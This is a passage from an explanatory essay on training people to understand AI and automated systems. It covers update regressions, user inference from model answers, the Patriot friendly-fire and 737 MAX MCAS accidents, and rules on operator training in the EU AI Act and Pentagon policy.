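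Facts like these most helped Kieras's participants, who did far better once they knew what each control acted on. But knowing what an agent can do doesn't let a user predict how it will behave. If the manual says that the agent can delete files without asking, the user still doesn't know whether it will mistake an old folder for rubbish. The manual can only report how often the agent made that error in tests.

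A user can ask a conversational agent what it would do, but the reply is another output of the same model and may not match what the agent later does. In Hong and Roth's experiment, GPT-4's explanations raised people's confidence much more than their accuracy.

Conversation also makes each person's experience less typical. A model's output depends on the wording of the request and on everything earlier in the exchange, so two colleagues who have read the same manual may see different behaviour and draw different conclusions. Some products also keep notes from past conversations, so practice changes the system a little.

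### When an update moves the mistakes

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested what happens when an AI improves while someone is working with it. Online workers played a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time, and its mistakes followed a pattern, such as always misjudging blue squares. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct answer and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also have the answer worked out for them, which earned nothing. Accepting every answer also earned nothing on average, so workers could make money only by learning where Marvin failed.

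Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85 per cent. For some workers, Marvin now made only a subset of its old mistakes, such as misjudging small blue squares, and these workers did better after the update. For others, Marvin began to misjudge objects it had previously got right. They did worse than workers whose Marvin had not improved, because they had to learn a new pattern of mistakes.

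The loss can be large under the game's payment rules. A worker who knows the old pattern perfectly accepts 80 of every 100 answers, all of them correct, and earns 320 cents. If the new version makes only 15 mistakes, but all on objects where this worker has learned to trust the AI, the worker accepts 65 correct answers and 15 wrong ones, and earns 260 − 240 = 20 cents.

Players of this game found out after every round whether they had been right. Relearning would take much longer in the researchers' other example, a doctor whose AI predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. An update then raises its accuracy from 95 to 98 per cent, but its remaining mistakes are on elderly patients.

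Bansal and colleagues propose a score for how well an update preserves what users have learned:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

A score of 1 means that the new version makes no new mistakes. The researchers trained models to predict repeat offending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second version was always better overall, but the scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At the lowest score, the new model failed on 60 per cent of the cases that the old one had got right. Few updates involve 25 times as much data, so these scores may exaggerate the usual problem. The researchers could also raise the scores by penalising new mistakes during training, often with little loss of accuracy.

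Language models have the same problem. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared old and new versions of five small open models. The updates raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. But on one set of short programming problems, the old versions solved 43 to 125, and each new version failed on 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved. In an arithmetic example, a teacher has five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday. The old model correctly calculated the week's income as $7,425. The new one answered $2,925, the total you get by counting only one weekday.

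Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs that an answer had broken, such as the new model's low confidence. Some signs helped on some tasks, but none worked for every task and every update. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. They also suggest that changing a model's standing instructions or the software around it could break individual answers in the same way, so a user might face new mistakes even when the model's name and version stay the same.

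*MUSCLE* (2024) argues that updates should avoid new mistakes and, when they can't correct an answer, at least stay consistent with what users expect. This makes sense for someone who has learned to recognise and fix a particular mistake, since they might miss a different wrong answer.

*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that "update opacity", users' inability to see how an update has changed a system's reasoning, is worst for people who knew the old version well and trusted it. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. It also cites evidence that merely telling people about an update can help repair their trust after a failure.

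Documentation could therefore have a clear advantage here. A supplier can run both versions on the same few thousand cases and list the kinds of case where the new one does worse. A user would come across those cases only by chance, one at a time. The supplier could also turn the list into a short practice session for experienced users, who might otherwise skim the note because they think they know the system.

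### What people infer from one good answer

Nobody can try a language model on every question, so people see a few answers and guess how it will do on the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 such guesses about questions from 79 tasks. Each person estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw its answer to another question, and could then revise the estimate.

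For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise. Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. A program trained on the survey estimated that people had a 46 per cent chance of revising after a wrong answer and a 32 per cent chance after a right one.

Some of the revisions were reasonable but mistaken. People who saw the model Llama-2 keep track of players swapping positions in a football match became more confident that it could answer another question with almost the same wording, but it got that question wrong.

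People can even make more mistakes with a more capable model. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user soon learns to give the first model only arithmetic, and gets correct answers. But the user may conclude that the second model can do any mathematics, and so get wrong answers when using it for single-variable calculus.

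Their evidence that this happens with real models is weaker. Of eight models, GPT-4 scored best when the researchers assumed that users would rely on a model at 50 per cent confidence, and worst when they assumed that users needed 99 per cent. But at the stricter setting all eight scores lay between 0.379 and 0.392. The score at that setting is close to the average doubt people would have about the questions a model gets wrong, which was about 38 per cent for GPT-4 and 39 per cent for Alpaca, a much weaker model. The researchers also used their program to estimate these beliefs from 500 pairs of questions, instead of asking people. It is safer to conclude that people were bad at foreseeing the failures of all eight models.

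Those models are now old, and current ones make far fewer simple mistakes but are still uneven. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. The top five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86 per cent when they had to be right across repeated tries and all four variants in a family.

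Some of that drop is to be expected, because a model that is right 97 per cent of the time would get four independent questions all right only about 89 per cent of the time. But the drop still matters to users, because one successful try is not enough to show that the model is reliable across a family of questions. If 14 families in 100 contain a failure and a single try fails three times in 100, someone who tries one question once has about an 11 per cent chance of seeing the model succeed in a family where it is unreliable.

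The rate should be lower for ordinary questions, because Kelly and colleagues built every family around a question that at least one recent model had failed. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers also involved visual perception. The exam left out agents, whose mistakes can build up over a long job, although agents may notice and correct them.

People struggle with an AI's uneven abilities because they expect it to find the same tasks hard as they do. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people treat an AI's failure on a task that is easy for humans, or its success on a hard one, as strong evidence of its overall ability. Both inferences can be badly wrong for a model that miscounts coffee mugs but writes excellent programs.

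Anthis and colleagues tested whether the same habit affects how much people would pay to use an AI. Participants watched an AI draw ten diagrams, then bid for the chance to use it and win 50 cents if it succeeded. Those who had seen it fail on simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average, compared with 25 cents for those who had seen it fail on complex ones, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.161). However, participants' stated expectations of AI fell more after failures on simple diagrams (p = 0.036).

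The mistakes in that experiment were unusually easy to understand, because they all fell on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Anthis and colleagues suggest that how clearly people can see an AI's abilities matters more than whether those abilities resemble a person's. Their example is a calculator, which people use without hesitation even though it is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at everything else. If they are right, a trainer can teach people to recognise even strange mistakes, as long as the mistakes follow a pattern.

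Some people try to find the pattern themselves. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), some participants tested an AI partner on moves that seemed obvious before deciding what role to give it later. The paper recommends giving people chances to do this when little is at stake, much like the practice round in the surveillance game. But a user learns little from one success on an obvious case. Asking for the same thing in four different ways and checking whether the answers agree would be more informative, though a model can also be consistently wrong.

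### Does using the system correct a wrong belief?

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) followed 240 people as they used a simulated assistant for three tasks. The assistant was right 30 per cent of the time when finding grammatical errors, 60 per cent when planning travel and 90 per cent when answering questions about pictures. After each answer, people learned whether it was correct and estimated the chance that the next one would be.

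The researchers compared these estimates with those of an ideal reasoner. Suppose someone starts with an estimate p and holds it as firmly as if it came from S earlier answers. After c correct answers and f wrong ones, the estimate should be:

(S × p + c) ÷ (S + c + f)

With p = 0.7 and S = 10, one wrong answer should lower the estimate to 7 ÷ 11, or about 64 per cent. On average, people moved their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have, which here would mean an estimate of about 67 per cent.

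That average combines two kinds of response. *The Belief Update Gate*, a reanalysis of the data by the same researchers, found that 67.3 per cent of the estimates hadn't changed at all. The rest moved almost as far as the formula requires. People were more likely to change an estimate when the result was far from what they had expected, which is another reason for trainers to use surprising failures. An unchanged estimate doesn't prove that someone learned nothing, because people may round their answers or not bother to enter a small change.

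Users also carry beliefs about the system from one task to the next. Someone whose estimate was ten points higher at the end of one task started the next about three or four points higher. Biswas and colleagues regard this as a mistake, because a rational user would start afresh. That seems too strict, since a well-made assistant might be good at several things. But carrying over an estimate would mislead anyone who moved from pictures to grammar in this experiment, which suggests that practice on one task is poor preparation for judging the system on another.

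People may also learn less from an AI's successes than from a person's. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people identical runs of results, attributed to an AI, a human forecaster or a random device. A better record raised people's expectations most when they thought it was a human's.

All these participants got prompt and accurate feedback, which ordinary work often lacks. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues in which experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them 24 per cent faster. The tools made them 19 per cent slower, but after the trial the programmers still believed they had been about 20 per cent faster. Coding tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the mistaken belief is still relevant because a programmer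 who finishes a job with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it. More practice may therefore not correct the impression.

### Which earlier results probably hold

The findings about rare failures should apply at least as strongly to language models. Drivers could see the fog or the sharp bend they had read about, but often nothing about a question shows that a model will get it wrong. Users will therefore find it harder to remember the right warning when they need it, and suppliers will find it harder to time reminders. People who have seen an agent invent a source may become careful about sources but still trust its arithmetic, just as the Berlin students became careful only about the kind of failure they had encountered.

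Teaching people about a system's weak areas will help only if its mistakes fall into areas they can recognise. If a model gives a right answer on one try and a wrong one on the next, a trainer can instead teach people to check its answers, for instance by running tests on a program before accepting it. Checking also remains useful after the system is updated.

A six-page document is much less certain to help people divide work with a coding agent as quickly as it did with the surveillance agent. That document described one job, whereas an agent that writes code, searches the web and edits spreadsheets may be reliable at one task and poor at another, and the next version may reverse that. Of the experiments described so far, the lesson trials with GPT-3.5 come closest to this case, but the main trial had no group without a document.

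Short experiments also don't show how people adapt over months. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 studies of people working with software agents and found that few dealt with how such teams improve in the long run.

Designers can also try to fit the system to the user. In *Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction* (2024), a dialogue system that adapted to people's expectations completed significantly more conversations successfully than versions that didn't. Such adaptation could reduce the need for preparation, but it would make documentation harder to write because the system would behave differently for each user.

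In a useful trial, one group would read a document about a current agent, a second would use the agent freely, and a third would work through chosen cases with feedback. Researchers would then test everyone on close variants of familiar tasks and replace the model halfway through, as Bansal and colleagues did. Half of each group would get a note of what had changed. The results would show which group recovers fastest, and whether the note is more helpful to people who learned by reading than to people who learned by doing.

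## What do air defence, aviation and the law show about training operators?

In most of the experiments, people who misunderstood a system lost points or a few cents. With the US Army's Patriot air defence missiles and Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, people died after automation behaved in ways its operators did not expect. Investigators' reports on both describe in detail what the operators' preparation left out.

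Neither case is a controlled comparison. Investigators studied crews after something had gone wrong, and did not count how many equally trained crews had coped with similar problems. Both systems also used rules written by programmers rather than a learned model, so somebody could have explained those rules to the operators.

### Patriot in 2003

A Patriot battery's radar tracks objects in the air, and its software classifies them. In semi-automatic mode the battery fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked with the system for 35 years, reports in *Patriot Wars* that the logic for automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system meant to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at much lower altitudes, where the software has far more chances to misclassify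 other objects as missiles.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. They also engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, so Patriot shot down about one flight in 20,000, but by Hawley's count two of its 11 engagements were mistakes. As with the target recogniser's flags, how far an operator should trust an alarm depends on how many friendly aircraft are flying nearby.

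The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the software's criteria were a certain flight profile and the lack of a reply to an electronic identification signal. These criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and were so broad that a descending jet fitted them. The Tornado didn't reply, probably because its identification equipment had lost power without warning the crew. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the operators knew little about what else was flying nearby.

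The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide. The British inquiry found that they were fully trained, but that their training had focused on recognising generic threats, not on threats specific to Iraq or on identifying false alarms. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had followed existing procedures.

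If the crew had waited, the Tornado would probably have changed course and the software would have reclassified it. A trainer could have built a diagnostic case from this, since an aircraft coming in to land soon turns, while a missile aimed at the battery presumably keeps heading towards it. But waiting is dangerous when the missile is real. A written warning about false alarms would not have taught the crew how long they could safely wait, which is a judgement people need to practise.

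The F-18 was shot down less than two weeks later, under a procedure meant to prevent another mistake. Commanders had ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before anything fired, but the software stayed in automatic mode. When radar interference produced a false missile track, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to be ready, intending only to prepare. In automatic mode, a ready launcher fires at whatever the software has classified as a threat. There was no ballistic missile where the interceptor was heading, and it hit the F-18 instead.

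Hawley thinks the officer either didn't know that readying the launchers would fire them or forgot it under pressure. If the officer didn't know, one sentence in a manual would have fixed that, and a prediction test could have revealed the gap with one question: if a battery is in automatic mode with its launchers on standby, what happens when you ready them? Forgetting is harder to prevent, particularly when a procedure is new to everyone. Rehearsal might have helped, and so might a display that warned the officer what the order would do.

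### Drills, free play and practice

An Army board of inquiry criticised Patriot training for emphasising "rote drills" over high-level judgement. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, explain why the Army had trained crews this way. Drills suit setting up a battery, which follows a fixed sequence. The Army taught the air battle in much the same way, even though operators in the battle have to work out what is happening before choosing what to do. A trainee could meet the standard for every individual task and still not know how to fight the battle.

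Hawley and colleagues also distinguish deliberate practice, which is close to guided practice, from free play, which is close to hands-on exposure. Much of the training they observed in Patriot units was more like free play, with little supervision or feedback. The crews spent plenty of time at the console, but this apparently did little to prepare them for a false alarm.

Automation can make time at the console less useful as training. If the software filters the information and identifies the tracks, trainees may never see the evidence they would need to identify one themselves. Hawley and colleagues therefore raise, as a question for research, whether crews should learn on less automated equipment first. The Patriot losses can't show whether that would help.

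The Defense Science Board wanted training to include complex scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Hawley and colleagues agree, but warn that just adding the 2003 accidents to the scenarios would turn them into another routine. The Berlin experiments with staged failures are another reason to vary the surprises. Hawley and colleagues would also teach crews how reliable the automation is, why it fails, and which situations make failure more likely. Much of that could go in a document, provided testers have found the weaknesses and the supplier is honest about them.

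They also thought the training was too short. A US officer could qualify to control a Patriot battery's fire after about eight months, while an Israeli officer needed at least 31 months of training and service. American air traffic controllers, whose job is similar in some ways, needed 28 to 40 months. These figures show that other organisations considered the work harder to learn, but nobody compared error rates, so they don't show that longer training prevents mistakes.

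The Army has since added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses and taught crews to question the software's classifications. It also developed a desktop trainer for less experienced crew, described in *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses were not much longer, that soldiers still left the job before becoming proficient, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. This is the judgement of one insider, though an unusually well-informed one who had warned the Army about the risks of automatic mode in 1992.

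### A function missing from the manual

The 737 MAX's engines are larger than the previous 737's and are mounted higher and further forward. In some unusual conditions, such as near a stall, they make the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When a sensor showed that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

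The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), describes how the original version of MCAS could go wrong. It relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors. If that sensor failed and showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down in level flight. Pilots could correct this with an electric switch, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, and five seconds later it pushed again. Each push moved the stabiliser a further fixed amount, however far it had already moved. After several pushes, pilots could no longer hold the nose up by pulling on the control column.

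False sensor readings set off MCAS more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The pilots' operations manual did not describe MCAS. In 2016 Boeing redesigned the function to work at low speeds too. Within hours of getting approval, it asked the FAA to let it remove references to MCAS from the manual, and the FAA agreed, according to a congressional finding quoted by AirInsight. Pilots who already flew the previous 737 could convert to the MAX by taking a short computer-based course. They didn't have to train in a simulator, according to PBS's *FAA clears Boeing 737 Max to fly again*. A course can't teach a function it leaves out, so the accidents are weak evidence about whether computer-based training works in general.

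Ordinary flying was unlikely to teach pilots about MCAS, because the system was meant for conditions that airliners rarely enter and Boeing had designed the MAX to feel like its predecessor. The Ethiopian captain had more than 5,500 hours on 737s, including 103 on the MAX, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). He may never have seen MCAS activate in those 103 hours. His airline owned a MAX simulator, but he had reportedly not trained on it.

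The day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS activated wrongly on the same aircraft. A third pilot, travelling in the spare seat, recognised what was happening and told the crew to use two switches to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, presumably without having read about MCAS, so a person can respond correctly to a system without knowing why it is misbehaving. But the captain's entry in the maintenance log listed the warnings and didn't mention the switches, so the next crew didn't learn what had worked.

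FlightGlobal reports that Boeing at first defended the design by saying pilots could disable MCAS with the established procedure for a runaway stabiliser. The earlier flight shows that this was possible, but not that an airline could rely on it, since that crew had a third pilot to help and the other two crews crashed.

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered crews to use a revised version of the procedure. Airlines therefore had better written instructions by the time of the Ethiopian flight, but knowing which switches to use was not enough to save its pilots. Ethiopian investigators found that the pilots cut power to the stabiliser but then couldn't move it by hand, and they apparently restored the power shortly before the final dive.

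### Which failures could training have fixed?

The FAA listed seven safety issues that had to be resolved before the MAX could fly again. Only one was about how crews recognised and responded to the failure, and even for that one the FAA relied on software changes as well as new procedures and training. MCAS now compares the readings from the two sensors and does not activate if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It pushes the nose down only once per event, and stops while the pilots can still control the aircraft. The FAA's principle was that safe flight after a stabiliser failure must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure.

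American airline pilots also had to complete special training before flying the MAX. AIN (2020) reported that the FAA's draft requirements included a session in a full simulator that demonstrated MCAS activating in or near a stall.

| What went wrong | Main kind of failure | What would address it |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile fitted a descending jet | Design | Criteria based on the threats in that war |
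| Patriot crews had not practised identifying false alarms | Training | Ambiguous cases with feedback |
| An order to ready the launchers made them fire | Design and training | A warning on the display, and rehearsal |
| MCAS relied on one sensor and activated repeatedly | Design | Comparing sensors and limiting activation |
| The 737 MAX manual did not describe MCAS | Documentation | A description of what it does and how to stop it |
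| Pilots converted to the MAX without simulator training | Training | Practice in a simulator |

Sorting failures in this way matters because a new course usually costs a manufacturer less than a new design. If a fault leaves even a well-prepared crew too little time to respond, better training mainly lets the manufacturer blame someone else. The original MCAS comes close to being such a fault. The Tornado case is less clear, because narrower criteria, a working identification signal or a crew used to false alarms might each have prevented the loss. The British inquiry named eight contributory factors, and crew training was only part of one.

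### What the rules demand

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Wood also quotes a requirement that personnel have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods". The armed services must certify that operators have been trained in a weapon's capabilities and tactics, and must review that training so that operators and commanders understand the weapon's limits in realistic conditions.

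This goes beyond handing out a manual, but the directive sets no test of understanding, and Wood observes that it doesn't explore how to establish one. A service could certify that every operator had finished a course without finding out what any of them expected the system to do. An older requirement, that automated weapons stay under "positive human control", was equally vague. In Hawley's experience, developers and users were confident that they met it even when this meant little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

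The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, would not have covered either accident. It excludes systems used only for military purposes and leaves airliners mainly to aviation law, and it probably doesn't count software that only follows hand-written rules as AI. Its strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education and medicine.

A supplier of such a system must provide instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and known risks. The supplier must also design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. An organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A separate article requires suppliers and users of AI systems in general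 to take measures to give their staff a sufficient level of "AI literacy".

The literacy duty applied from February 2025, and the 2024 text set August 2026 as the start of most high-risk duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties until no later than December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. It also proposed replacing employers' literacy duty with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage literacy. Employers should check the latest consolidated text before relying on the 2024 dates and wording.

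| Rule | Information | Practice | Demonstrated understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Required, as part of training | Training required, but no particular cases | Certification of training, but no set test |
| AI Act (2024), instructions for use | Required | Not required | Not required |
| AI Act (2024), human oversight | The system must make its limits understandable | Overseers need training of no set kind | Overseers need competence, but no set test |
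| AI Act (2024), AI literacy | One way to comply | Another way to comply | Not required |

In its guidance on the literacy duty, the Commission warned employers that asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough. It also told them they did not have to measure what staff knew. An employer could therefore comply by running a course that left people confident but no better at predicting what the system would do.

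The FAA's training requirement was much more specific, because it named a function and the situation in which pilots had to see it work. A regulator can do this for one aircraft, but not for every program that screens job applicants or reads X-rays. A general law could instead require each supplier to provide a set of diagnostic cases along with the instructions, and each employer to record its operators' results. This would cost more than a signed form, but it would show who needed further training.

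### Should operators train like dog handlers?

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood argues for a more demanding kind of preparation, in which the operator of an opaque system becomes its handler, like a soldier who works with a combat dog. The handler can't see into the dog's mind, but after working with it for a long time can often sense when it is about to misbehave. On this view, familiarity matters more than transparency. A pet's owner may trust it more than an animal psychologist would, even though the psychologist knows more about why it behaves as it does.

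Armies don't expect a fully trained dog to work well with a stranger, so Wood wants handlers to start working with an AI system while developers are still training it. They would find out what data it learns from, see its mistakes and how developers correct them, and try to trick or break it. After deployment, they would help engineers investigate failures and have some say in how to retrain the system.

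Parts of this fit the evidence well. Someone who tries to break a system will see far more failures than someone who just uses it, and seeing failures in training helped the Berlin students. An officer who had helped test Patriot's standby procedure might have learned beforehand what readying a launcher did. Handlers who sit in on investigations would also get feedback that ordinary work often lacks.

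The evidence gives much less support to the idea that long experience produces reliable intuition. After months of driving with cruise control, some people had forgotten limits they never encountered, and others were confident despite knowing little about the system. Wood wants handlers to have well-honed "gut feelings" to use when there is no time to check, but people develop such feelings from cases where they soon find out whether they were right. If a handler's feeling is wrong and nobody tells them, more experience may only make them surer of it.

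Wood concedes part of this in a footnote, where he writes that trust that comes from familiarity may not make an animal's behaviour predictable and that some technical knowledge is also necessary. A handler could get much of this knowledge by reading, so documentation would still help.

Software also differs from a dog in ways that weaken the analogy. Wood points out that one fault can spread through a whole network of weapons, and that machines fail because of bad data or enemy interference, not fear. A handler can sense when a dog is nervous, but there is no obvious equivalent for software. The system may also change after the handler has learned how it behaves. Training the system is meant to remove its mistakes, so a handler who watched a target recogniser miss vehicles under snow in March may be wrong to distrust it on snow in June. The same problem arises with each later update.

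It would be more practical for operators to help test each version when it is nearly ready than to take part in all of its training. Developers of a large neural network can't usefully have a pilot sit with it for months while a computer adjusts its weights. They could give the pilot a week to look for failures, then add whatever the pilot finds to the document and the practice cases for everyone else. Useful preparation doesn't always take months, since the French aircrew got better at checking drones' reports after 45 minutes of practice.

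Wood presents the proposal as a sketch and has not tested it. He also sees a risk that handlers will grow too attached to their machines, and cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. A trial would need to compare handlers with operators who spent as many hours in guided practice on the finished system. Otherwise, any advantage might come from the extra time.

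Wood would also make handlers responsible for what their systems do, because their job is to judge when using one is safe. This is fair only if somebody has checked that they can make that judgement. After the F-18 was shot down, the Army's board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to be ready. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted, because the crews in both incidents had done what the Army had trained them to do.
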